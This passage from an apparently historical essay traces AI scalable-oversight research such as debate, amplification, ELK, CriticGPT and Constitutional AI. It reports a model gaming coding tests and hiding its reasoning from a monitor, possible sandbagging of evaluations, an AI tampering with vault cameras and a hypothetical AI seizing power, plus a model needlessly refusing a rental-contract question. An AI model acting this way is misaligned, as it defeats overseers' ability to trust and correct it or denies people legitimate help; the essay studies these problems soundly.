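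Two papers from mid-2024 were closer to debate. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by Nat McAleese and colleagues, introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in computer code. The 2022 critic had been trained only to imitate people, but CriticGPT was trained with RLHF. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described them, so the researchers knew which bugs the critic should find. On code with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

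CriticGPT shows that people carried ideas into OpenAI as well as out of it. McAleese had worked with Irving on Sparrow at DeepMind, and his co-author Maja Trebacz had worked with Irving on GopherCite. Irving saw both projects as preparation for debate. McAleese and Trebacz then joined OpenAI and worked on CriticGPT, which implemented at most half of a debate because the critic had no opponent to answer it.

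*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), by Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues, came closest to the full method. A strong model solved school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, judged its solutions. The strong model earned a reward for getting correct solutions accepted when it played a helpful role, and wrong solutions accepted when it played a sneaky one. The researchers trained the two models in turns, so each had to adapt to the other.

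As training went on, people who had little time became better at checking the helpful solutions and worse at catching the sneaky ones. Training for correct answers alone had made solutions harder for people to follow. Like debate, the game gives the players opposed rewards and has a judge weaker than they are. But neither player sees or answers the other's solution, so the sneaky player never has to defend a particular step. The idea came from 2021 work by Cem Anil and colleagues, which Saunders and colleagues had described as a study of variants of debate, so it seems fair to call the game a relative of debate.

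### The departures of 2024

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team, less than a year into its four-year plan. Both mid-2024 papers, which list Leike as an author, were nearly finished by then and still came out afterward.

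John Schulman, who had reviewed the 2018 debate paper, took charge of alignment research after Leike. He left in August. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, listed several other people who left around that time:

| Person | Earlier work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Jeff Wu | Book summaries, critiques and weak-to-strong generalization |
| Steven Bills | Critiques |
| Collin Burns | Weak-to-strong generalization |
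| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Weak-to-strong generalization and prover-verifier games |
| Yuri Burda | Prover-verifier games |

Saunders had also left. After Wu's departure, at least five of the seven members of the old Reflection team were gone, with only Ouyang and Chelsea Voss possibly remaining. Hilton's count of four out of seven was accurate in 2022, but within two years it was little help in predicting who would carry on the work.

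Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, told Goldman that only about 16 remained of the about 30 people there who had worked on the safety of future, more general AI systems. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than an organised walkout. His figures are one critic's estimate, and he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

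Kokotajlo also said that some of the people who stayed had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects. So OpenAI had ended the team but still allowed work on its subject. It probably lost more when the people who had set the team's direction left. Leike went to Anthropic with nearly the same agenda he had pursued at OpenAI. According to Mobile World Live, he said his new team would work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research".

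### Oversight at OpenAI since 2024

OpenAI has continued to use weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who had both worked on the weak-to-strong paper, wrote *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) with colleagues. The team had GPT-4o read the reasoning that a more capable model wrote out before acting. The stronger model sometimes cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem. GPT-4o caught this much more often when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalized the stronger model for suspicious reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

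This kind of monitoring depends on the model being candid when it doesn't expect to be punished for what it writes. Debate was supposed to work without that candor, by rewarding a second model for exposing the first.

The critique work led to a practical tool for reviewing code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) describes a model that reviews code, much of it written by other models, and that OpenAI had released as part of its coding product. The developers accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers soon ignore a reviewer that is often wrong. Saunders and colleagues had a harder goal in 2022, as they wanted critics that people could rely on to find problems they had missed themselves.

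No single team has replaced Superalignment as the one responsible for this work, and nobody since Schulman has been as clearly its leader. Outsiders may see only part of the work. Kokotajlo told Goldman that people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of general AI faced a "chilling effect", so a lack of papers is weaker evidence that little work is being done than it would be at a university.

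Ngo argues that at all three companies RLHF was supposed to be a first step towards something better, and that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". This seems a little too harsh on OpenAI. The book summaries were a real attempt at something better, and the critics went on to find bugs in working code. But he is right about the two methods from 2018. OpenAI appears never to have published an experiment in which it trained two language models to argue against each other before a judge, or a successor to the book project in which a model learned how to split up a task. None of the three inventors of debate has returned to OpenAI to do research, though Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

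## The Alignment Research Center, 2021–2026

Christiano originated iterated amplification, but at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he founded in Berkeley, California, he worked mainly on a problem that he believed amplification could not solve.

### A return to theory

At ARC, Christiano went back to theory, his main reason for leaving OpenAI. His doctorate was in learning theory, the mathematics of what algorithms can learn from data, and he told TIME that theory was his natural strength. He had spent four years on experiments largely because experimental work on alignment barely existed and he could help get it started at OpenAI.

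Christiano dates his work at ARC from March 2021 (Christiano, in *AI alignment*). He was the only person there when he made it public on 26 April in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021). ARC would work on what he called intent alignment, which he explained on AXRP as an AI system trying to do what you want. He planned to build a small team of theorists. Later, and perhaps quite soon, he expected to test the techniques from the theory and help AI companies adopt them.

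Four days later, in his online question-and-answer session, Christiano said he might hire about two researchers that year and then double the staff every year or two if things went well. He was looking for an algorithm that companies could use straight away and that would better prepare them for more capable systems. When a reader asked what work he was proudest of, he named making RLHF practical and a line of theory that had led him to amplification, then to a clear picture of its limits, and from there to the project he was starting.

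He had begun to describe those limits at OpenAI. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020), published that June, gives the example of a model that predicts what Alice will say next. To do this well, the model may need a detailed representation of what Alice is thinking. Its trainers can check a prediction by waiting for her to speak, but they can't check the model's answer to "What is Alice thinking?" this way. If they reward answers that sound right, the model may learn to give plausible answers whether or not they are true.

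More than seven months before he left OpenAI, Christiano concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own, because neither would ever reveal everything a model had learned. He told a reader that he hadn't become more pessimistic about amplification and was only trying to identify its hardest cases. Still, his method had begun to change before he left, so the move was not the cause.

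### Why amplification fails in the worst case

Christiano's 2021 essay *My research methodology* describes how he worked. He would think of a way to train an AI system, then try to tell a plausible story in which the system ends up strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. One such story was enough to reject the method, even if the events in it were unlikely. This let him test ideas quickly without predicting what neural networks would actually learn. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method that survived, and thought it about as likely as not that theory would produce no big insights.

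His story about amplification and debate goes roughly like this:

1. A model learns to predict video by searching through a huge number of possible descriptions of the physical world and keeping one that fits.
2. That description also covers things no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. This makes it valuable, and there is no good substitute.
3. The search took far more work than the finished model can do when it answers a question, and produced too many intermediate results for the model to memorize. So there seems to be no way to break the search into pieces for assistants, as in amplification, or for debaters.
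4. If people refuse to rely on a description they can't check, they lose out to competitors who do rely on it. If they do rely on it, the system may find a plan in which computers out of view hack the cameras and show everyone a pleasing fiction.

Counting primes splits neatly into smaller counts, but a skill that a network learns from millions of videos may have no such structure, or none that a person could find.

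### The guarded vault

ARC's first technical report came out that December. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned the worry about inaccessible information into a concrete problem, usually called ELK. (Buck Shlegeris, the second author on amplification, was among those they thanked for comments.)

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system runs it. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the current camera footage and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People rate some of these predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos the model rates highly.

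Some of those actions may do nothing to protect the diamond. They might replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. People watching the video would see nothing wrong and approve the actions. Yet the predictor could hardly have predicted the video correctly without taking the tampering into account, so it has information that they lack. More cameras might help for a while, but the owner would have to keep adding them as the security system found ways to fool them. Christiano and colleagues wanted instead to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there and get an honest answer.

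The obvious approach is to add a second output to the network, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions. People can supply the right answers only in cases simple enough for them to be sure what happened. The hope is that a reporter trained on these easy cases will also be honest about hard ones. Whether it will is close to the question Irving and Amodei had disagreed about at OpenAI.

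At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's computation corresponds to the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
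|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled thief swaps it for a fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last case, and people can't use that case for training because they would label it wrongly. If a few such mistakes get into the training data, they make the problem worse because the human simulator reproduces them and scores higher.

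### What debate and amplification could add

Christiano and colleagues treated the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" tries to describe a situation where that training produces a dishonest reporter. In all the early proposals, the builder tried to find training cases that would expose the human simulator.

One proposal was to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then say what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer happens to check only a few others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will give the wrong answer and be penalized in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred. This reporter passes the training but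 will still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no person has discovered.

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling might each produce AI assistants that can do science and explain it, so that people come to understand the transistors too. People could then stage more sophisticated attacks on the vault and label them correctly. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the assistants would be as honest and helpful as anyone could wish. This assumption set aside obfuscated arguments and all the other problems with debate. Christiano had spent some time on those problems, and he now thought that solving them all would still leave the most severe difficulties.

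The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation required. The predictor got its knowledge through gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which improves a network's predictions through many small changes that nobody has to understand. Science adds to people's knowledge only in steps that somebody can follow, so it may need far more computation to learn the same things. Christiano and colleagues compared a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, which might take much more computation to train.

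ARC wanted a solution that would add only a little to the cost of training the vault's system, because a developer could gain an advantage by skipping an expensive one. Within that budget, people and their assistants might learn a lot, but not everything the predictor had learned. A dishonest reporter could then imitate what these well-informed people would believe. It would answer correctly whenever they could work out the answer, but incorrectly when a plan relied on something they had not learned.

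The builder next proposed imitative generalization, which is closely related to learning the prior, the approach Christiano had suggested as a way around obfuscated arguments. The method searches directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would best help them predict the video, instead of waiting for assistants to do science. If gradient descent is so good at finding knowledge, people might as well use something like it themselves. But the picture that predicts best may contain no diamonds or robbers, only something like particles and fields. People could follow it and predict the video perfectly without knowing whether anyone had stolen the diamond.

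Christiano and colleagues concluded that debate, amplification and imitative generalization "still don't address ELK", even if every other objection to them had an answer.

Christiano and colleagues show only that the methods fail in a conceivable situation, and they give no evidence that any real network is in that situation. When they looked inside large language models, they recognized some structures and failed to recognize many others, and they left open whether such models mostly use human concepts. Their case against amplification also depends on the limit on resources, since they accept that people with AI assistants might be able to translate the predictor's knowledge given enough time.

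Christiano and colleagues also mention a more hopeful view, in which developers use debate or recursive reward modelling only for fairly weak systems, which then help to find a better method for stronger ones. They preferred not to rely on this view, but they didn't claim to have refuted it. Leike's team at OpenAI later planned something close to this approach.

Amplification even has a place in their own long-term plan, which they illustrate with Cakey, an AI system trained to bake delicious cakes. People score each cake from 1 to 10, and once Cakey is clever enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to give it tens for ever. The plan for avoiding this has four steps:

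1. Search for instructions that would allow a person, with the help of amplification, to bake as well as Cakey.
2. Solve ELK, so that people can translate whatever strange model of the world the instructions contain into facts they care about, such as whether anyone is still alive.
3. Have the person and their helpers score possible futures, giving high marks when people are safe and free to decide later what they want.
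4. Train a new system on those scores.

The ELK report presents ELK as containing much of the difficulty of the whole plan. Christiano had therefore stopped trying to improve amplification, though he still expected to need it. The report is a borderline case of new published work on the method itself, because it adds a serious argument about what amplification can't do but nothing about how to do it better.

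### Penalties for dishonest reporters

Since better data wouldn't separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues tried to tell them apart by how they compute their answers. Each proposal adds a training penalty that should be larger for the human simulator.

| What the training penalizes | Why it might favour honesty | How a dishonest reporter might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Translating a few concepts is simpler than simulating a whole person | If the predictor is very large, translation may be the more complicated job |
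| Computing time | A translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | The training cases may be easy enough to simulate cheaply |
| Reliance on late stages of the predictor's computation | The theft shows up there before the finished video does | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear that there will be a theft |
| Working equally well with many different predictors | A translator fits only the predictor it was made for | The reporter can memorize its own predictor and talk nonsense about any other |
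| Inconsistent answers about similar cases | A simulator reports tampering only when people could see it | The reporter can learn to keep its story straight |

None of these held up in the worst case. Penalties on computing time looked more promising than most, especially when combined with consistency checks, because lying consistently across many cases might take more computation than telling the truth. The same idea was part of debate's original appeal, although these penalties and checks don't include an opponent to challenge the lie.

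Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. ARC invited outsiders to try, offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for promising strategies. In the first round, it evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. The research group EleutherAI also worked on the problem. Its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that the usual way to find out what a model believes is to ask it, but that we can't rely on this when the model knows things we don't.

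### Heuristic arguments

ARC later approached ELK by looking for the reasons behind a model's behaviour. The formal tool for this is a heuristic argument, which uses step-by-step reasoning from what is known about a model's structure to give a best estimate of what the model will do, without proving it. Proofs about large neural networks are usually infeasible, and tests cover only the cases that somebody tries. Heuristic arguments use the default assumption that two quantities are unrelated unless someone has found a connection between them. Unlike the conclusion of a valid proof, the estimate can change if a later argument identifies a connection.

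Suppose the vault has a scale under its pedestal and a camera. The predictor gives a 90% chance that the camera will show a diamond and a 90% chance that the scale will register one. If the two are unrelated, the chance that both detect a diamond should be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If the predictor instead puts that chance at 90%, the extra nine percentage points need an explanation.

Someone now finds a quantity inside the predictor that is 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. Both instruments detect a diamond when it is 1, and neither does when it is 0. The new estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 90%, which leaves nothing to explain. The quantity looks a lot like the predictor's own record of whether there is a diamond on the pedestal, and finding it required no labeled videos.

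Next, the system proposes a plan that would feed false readings to both instruments. The instruments still agree, but the internal quantity is now 0, so the usual explanation no longer accounts for their agreement. That alone is a reason to reject the plan, even if nobody can work out how it would produce the false readings. ARC calls this kind of check mechanistic anomaly detection.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked through a very simple case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, where small patterns called gliders travel across the board. ARC aimed to identify the gliders by searching for the reason behind correlations in a model's output. It described finding explanations as a relatively unambitious goal for research on the inner workings of models, and argued that if even this is intractable, the whole field has a problem. A formal definition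 of an explanation makes finding one a well-posed search, and ARC thought there was a plausible argument that the search is feasible.

The argument was plausible but far from a working method. The right explanation in the vault example was a single quantity with two values, but in a large network it could be spread over millions of parameters, and a different explanation might fit the training cases equally well.

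Heuristic arguments also have little to do with arguments in a debate, since no opponent attacks them and no human judge has to find them convincing. Nor do they rely on people splitting a question into parts they can answer, as iterated amplification does. ARC was still working on how to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, but by this stage it was no longer using either of the 2018 methods.

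### Barnes and METR

Beth Barnes was still at OpenAI in April 2021, when she explained debate on the AXRP podcast. She later founded METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which began inside ARC as ARC Evals (METR's *Paul Christiano*). Christiano served on its board and as a technical adviser, but no longer has any connection with it.

ARC's evaluators tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023, TIME wrote that the two companies asked ARC when they wanted to know whether to release a model. Christiano said his good relations with people at both companies had made the arrangement particularly easy, though he thought they would have wanted evaluations anyway.

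METR measures what AI systems can do. In an interview with Barnes, 80,000 Hours highlighted METR's tests of whether models could copy themselves and survive without human permission, and of how well they can help with AI research, which might let them improve themselves. This work differs from debate because an evaluation needs no opponent and doesn't change the model.

Barnes's work on debate and her work at METR share a concern about concealment. In the physics debates, she had watched people hide behind vague answers and ambiguous words. At METR, she worried that a model might hide its abilities. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers could recognize that it is being tested, work out that a high score would cause trouble, and do a mediocre job on purpose. She didn't think this was likely at the time, but the test would not be much use if evaluators saw the same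 result from a harmless model and from a dangerous one that was underperforming deliberately.

For that reason, Barnes valued being able to read a model's written reasoning, and she saw two ways that training could undermine this. Training that rewards only correct final answers might gradually push the reasoning away from ordinary English. Training that also punishes suspicious-looking thoughts might teach the model to write something innocent while pursuing the same plan, as OpenAI's researchers found in their monitoring experiments. These worries would occur to any careful evaluator, so they are weak evidence that she took anything from debate beyond her experience of it.

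She also questioned testing models just before their public release. By then the developer has already spent heavily on the model, its own staff may be using it, and somebody could steal it. She wanted companies to evaluate their existing models before starting a large training run, and to check again partway through. She suggested that testing before release could do harm if it delayed outsiders from seeing a dangerous model and raising the alarm.

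ARC brought together Christiano and Barnes, who had written the 2020 assessment of obfuscated arguments, and it was free to pursue whatever they thought best. They had suggested two ways forward for debate. Christiano pursued the one that involved learning the prior, which led him to ELK, and Barnes turned to measuring capabilities. Sympathetic leadership was not enough to make ARC a home for debate, most likely because the two no longer thought debate was the best use of their time.

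### Government and the OpenAI Foundation

Christiano later worked for the US government, first at the US AI Safety Institute and then at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he evaluated the most advanced AI models there, including their abilities relevant to national security, and worked on ways to reduce the risks.

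How much he still does at ARC is less certain. *Paul Christiano*, a profile by MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, listed him in August 2026 as ARC's executive director and a technical adviser at CAISI. METR also describes him as running ARC. Neither profile is dated, so either may be out of date. His own website still lists him as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and an adviser to the British AI Safety Institute, but doesn't mention CAISI. The most recent account, from the OpenAI Foundation, calls him only ARC's founder.

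That account is the September 2026 announcement that Christiano was joining the board of the Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across both organisations, and became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* describes him as a director of both organisations and refers to his government job in the past tense. The Foundation's own statement, which is the better authority, describes him as a current senior adviser at CAISI.

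The appointment lets one of the inventors of debate and amplification ask whether OpenAI supervises its models well enough. It doesn't put him in charge of research, and in the announcement he said only that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem" and that the committee's work was more important than ever. In 2023 he had wanted more people in policy who would not be seen as partisans of a laboratory, but as a board member he has to stay out of everything at CAISI that concerns OpenAI and out of all of CAISI's model evaluations, whichever company made the model.

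## Anthropic, 2021–2026

Dario Amodei co-wrote both 2018 papers, but he was more confident than Irving that good behaviour would carry over to more capable models. Their disagreement affects how necessary debate or amplification is. If Amodei is right, a model that is honest about things people can check will probably stay honest about things they can't, and an opponent to expose its lies may be unnecessary.

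Irving told 80,000 Hours that some of his doubt came from training models. DeepMind's Sparrow team had a model that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions inoffensively but readily wrote horrible racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that a much more capable model would surely apply the rule to poems. Irving accepted that generalization may improve with capability, but thought AI companies were relying on it too much. Anthropic's model Claude Fable had recently refused to help him with a mundane question about his rental contract, apparently because it mistook the question for a cyberattack.

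Amodei and Irving did agree that safety research needed strong language models. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that Amodei wrote a long, unreleased document around 2018 about how far computing power alone could take AI, and that he justified scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly as a way to help alignment research. Ngo believes Irving supported this strategy inside OpenAI and Christiano opposed it. So Amodei, who founded Anthropic, was the most committed to scale of debate's three inventors and the most hopeful about what it would do. Nobody from the Reflection team had joined him at Anthropic by August 2022.

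In Anthropic's first alignment paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless by the simplest means available. They began with a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. This was a small case of the generalization that Amodei expected. The prompt helped larger models more.

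Askell had planned debate experiments with Irving two years earlier, but the paper's introduction mentions debate and amplification in only one sentence. It cites them as a reason to study preference models, the reward models used in RLHF. If AI systems are going to train or evaluate each other, the results may depend on how well a model can tell good answers from bad ones. Askell and colleagues shared the worry that aligning extremely capable systems would be a different kind of problem. They thought the best way to study it was to start from a well-behaved model at the current level of ability, so they wanted to build that first.

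### Sandwiching

Researchers who want to test methods for supervising superhuman systems have no such systems to test them on. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, proposed a workaround that became known as sandwiching. The researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything they have written. When the ordinary people think they have succeeded, the experts check the work. If the experts find mistakes, the researchers change the method of supervision and try again. The aim is to find a method that works on the first attempt, so that people could eventually use it where there are no experts to ask.

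Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model is trained on far more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a lot of nonsense. Cotra asked whether people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version at Anthropic. Their participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a test that covers many school, university and professional subjects. The other had five minutes to answer questions about stories of around 5,000 words from the QuALITY dataset. The model could read the whole story, but the participants didn't have enough time to read it all.

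| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The experiment was small, with 100 questions in each condition and five participants per task. Bowman and colleagues also excluded the best participant from each group. This makes sense because these two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, and so could hardly represent people who know less than the system they supervise. But it also removes the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which nobody supervising a superhuman system could do.

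The worst result for oversight was that the assisted participants were overconfident. When their combined vote had 99% confidence, the most the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% of the time on the stories. Some participants had believed false statements that the model made confidently about subjects they didn't know.

How the participants used the model is more relevant to amplification than their scores. They found it useful to ask for facts and definitions before asking the whole question. Many also asked about each possible answer separately, clearing the model's memory in between so that mistakes would not carry over. One question was about a deed that limited a buyer to building single-family houses on plots of at least two acres, which is a negative covenant. A participant asked the model what a negative covenant was, then an affirmative covenant,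 then a covenant for quiet enjoyment, and only then asked which of these the limit was.

This is close to one round of amplification, although Bowman and colleagues trained no new model on the results. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues had left open whether people can find good subquestions. Here several people found them without instructions, though only for exam questions.

### Constitutional AI

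A month later, in December 2022, Anthropic published a method that needs much less human supervision. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a harmless assistant without any human judgements of which answers were harmful. People supplied only a list of about ten principles, called the constitution, and a few worked examples. The method has two stages, supervised learning (steps 1 to 3 below) and reinforcement learning (steps 4 and 5).

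1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to bring out bad behaviour. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. The researchers ask the model to criticize its answer in the light of one of the principles, and then to rewrite it. The model points out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and its new answer advises against it. They repeat this step several times with principles drawn at random.
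3. Another model learns to imitate the final answers.
4. That model writes two answers to each of many harmful requests, and an AI system chooses the better one according to a principle.
5. A preference model learns from these choices, together with human choices about which answers are more helpful. The assistant then trains to score well with it, as in ordinary RLHF.

RLHF usually needs tens of thousands of human judgements. People who compared the finished assistants preferred the one trained with Constitutional AI, which uses a model's judgements of harm, to those trained on human judgements of harm. It was also less evasive, explaining its objections instead of just declining to answer. Answers improved more when the model criticised them before rewriting them than when it rewrote them directly.

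The first stage has the same outline as amplification. A model improves its answer by going over it several times, and another model learns to produce the improved answer in one attempt. Bowman and colleagues grouped self-critique with amplification and recursive reward modelling, and Irving mentioned constitutional AI alongside amplification when he listed methods of scalable oversight for 80,000 Hours.

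But Constitutional AI lacks most of what made amplification distinctive. It doesn't split questions into smaller ones. Its critique stage runs once, whereas amplification depends on each new model helping to train a better one. Human values come from a short text instead of a person's choice of subquestions. The second stage is closer to recursive reward modelling, except that no person makes the final judgement about harm. Constitutional AI therefore seems to be a relative of amplification rather than new work on it.

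Constitutional AI also addressed an easier problem. People can usually tell whether an answer is harmful, and Bai and colleagues relied on that ability when they asked people to compare the finished assistants. They showed that a model can save labour by replacing human judges on a task that people can do, but not that it can judge what people can't. They wrote that AI supervision might work for very capable systems if the supervisor remains aligned and its abilities keep up with those of the system it supervises. Amplification was an attempt to keep the supervisor aligned by starting from a trusted person and never letting the model get far ahead of that person and their helpers. Constitutional AI depends on the model reading the principles as their writers meant them, including in cases the writers never thought of, so it relies on the kind of generalization that Irving distrusted.

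### Debates about short stories

Debate reached Anthropic largely through New York University, where Bowman also worked. His group there had tried it in 2022, with people arguing for different answers to QuALITY questions in one or two turns. The judges, who had 90 seconds to look at the story, did no better with the arguments than without them.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) changed the design so that the judge had to rely on the debaters. Two debaters could read the whole story, but the judge never saw it. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both supported their claims with short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates from the university's debating team. For comparison, the researchers devised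 consultancy, the single-expert test that Google DeepMind used the following year.

The scoring rule for judges was meant to make them honest about their doubts and careful with time. A judge who ended with probability p on the right answer, having chosen to continue t times, scored

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

A judge who says 50% straight away scores −1. One who continues twice scores about −0.42 if they end up 80% sure of the right answer, and about −2.42 if they end up 80% sure of the wrong one.

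Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% of the time with human consultants. Debates were also about a third shorter. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the passage that exposes a dishonest argument. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, mostly because the judge could not get them to reveal that passage.

The judges' scores were worse than their accuracy would suggest. They averaged −0.89 in debates, slightly better than answering 50% and stopping, and −1.24 in consultancies, which is worse than that. The penalty for extra rounds explains a little of this, but the scoring rule mainly penalizes confident mistakes. Judges who were at least 95% sure after a debate were right 88% of the time. Irving and Askell had worried about the judge in 2019, and this result suggests they were right to, even though the judges were mostly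 experienced debaters and could ask as many follow-up questions as they wanted.

Michael and colleagues examined every debate that the judge got wrong. In 46% of them the honest debater had not used an important piece of evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Practice might correct these mistakes, but more skilled debaters would also be better at lying. The researchers acknowledged that their dishonest debaters might have missed strategies that would beat honesty altogether.

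Unlike Barnes and Christiano, they saw no serious problem with obfuscated arguments. This is mildly encouraging at most, because the debaters had to reveal only 3.5% of a story on average to settle the question. An honest debater could therefore usually end an argument by quoting a line or two, which isn't possible for a physics problem whose answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

The comparison between debate and consultancy was not fully controlled either. The team started collecting debates in February 2023 but did not devise consultancy until June, and some of the participants changed in between. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the benefit of debate disappeared, with judges right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 rarely engaged with what its opponent had said, and about a third of the material it quoted in debates was material it had already quoted.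 It was also bad at arguing convincingly for wrong answers, so judges in consultancy were right more often when it defended a wrong answer than when it defended a right one.

### More persuasive debaters

Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a positive result with language models as debaters. The experiments also used QuALITY stories hidden from the judge, and software that checked quotations. Each debate had three rounds and the same total word limit as a consultancy, so that neither method gave the judge more to read.

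To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument. A second model, which had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to win over the judge. Neither step used the right answer. This matters because in real use nobody would know the right answer, so a developer could train debaters only to win.

| Experts | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No expert |
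|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The rows from different papers aren't strictly comparable, because the questions, judges and rules all differed. Within the second study, debate beat consultancy for both human and AI judges. Part of the improvement over a judge with no expert comes just from seeing quotations, as in Google DeepMind's later experiment.

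The more interesting finding is about what happens as debaters improve. Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision, and gave each an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. They then rated each debater separately for the debates in which it defended the right answer and those in which it defended the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when they were right, and this advantage was larger for the stronger debaters. When two copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate if the model was more persuasive. In consultancy the trend went the other way, and more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

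That is the best evidence so far in this history for the central claim of 2018, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it comes from only one kind of task. Khan and colleagues pointed out that their debaters had already been through RLHF, which inclines models towards honesty, so a deceptive model might argue more successfully for the wrong answer. The experts differed from the judges only in having read the story, and may not have reasoned any better. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could have invented a story in which its answer was true.

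Irving had concluded from an early debate at OpenAI that judges should be able to speak. But when Khan and colleagues tested debates with and without questions from human judges, accuracy was the same. This might be because the debaters had already quoted most of what mattered. When judges were wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen weak quotations, and questions from someone who hadn't read the story may do little to fix that.

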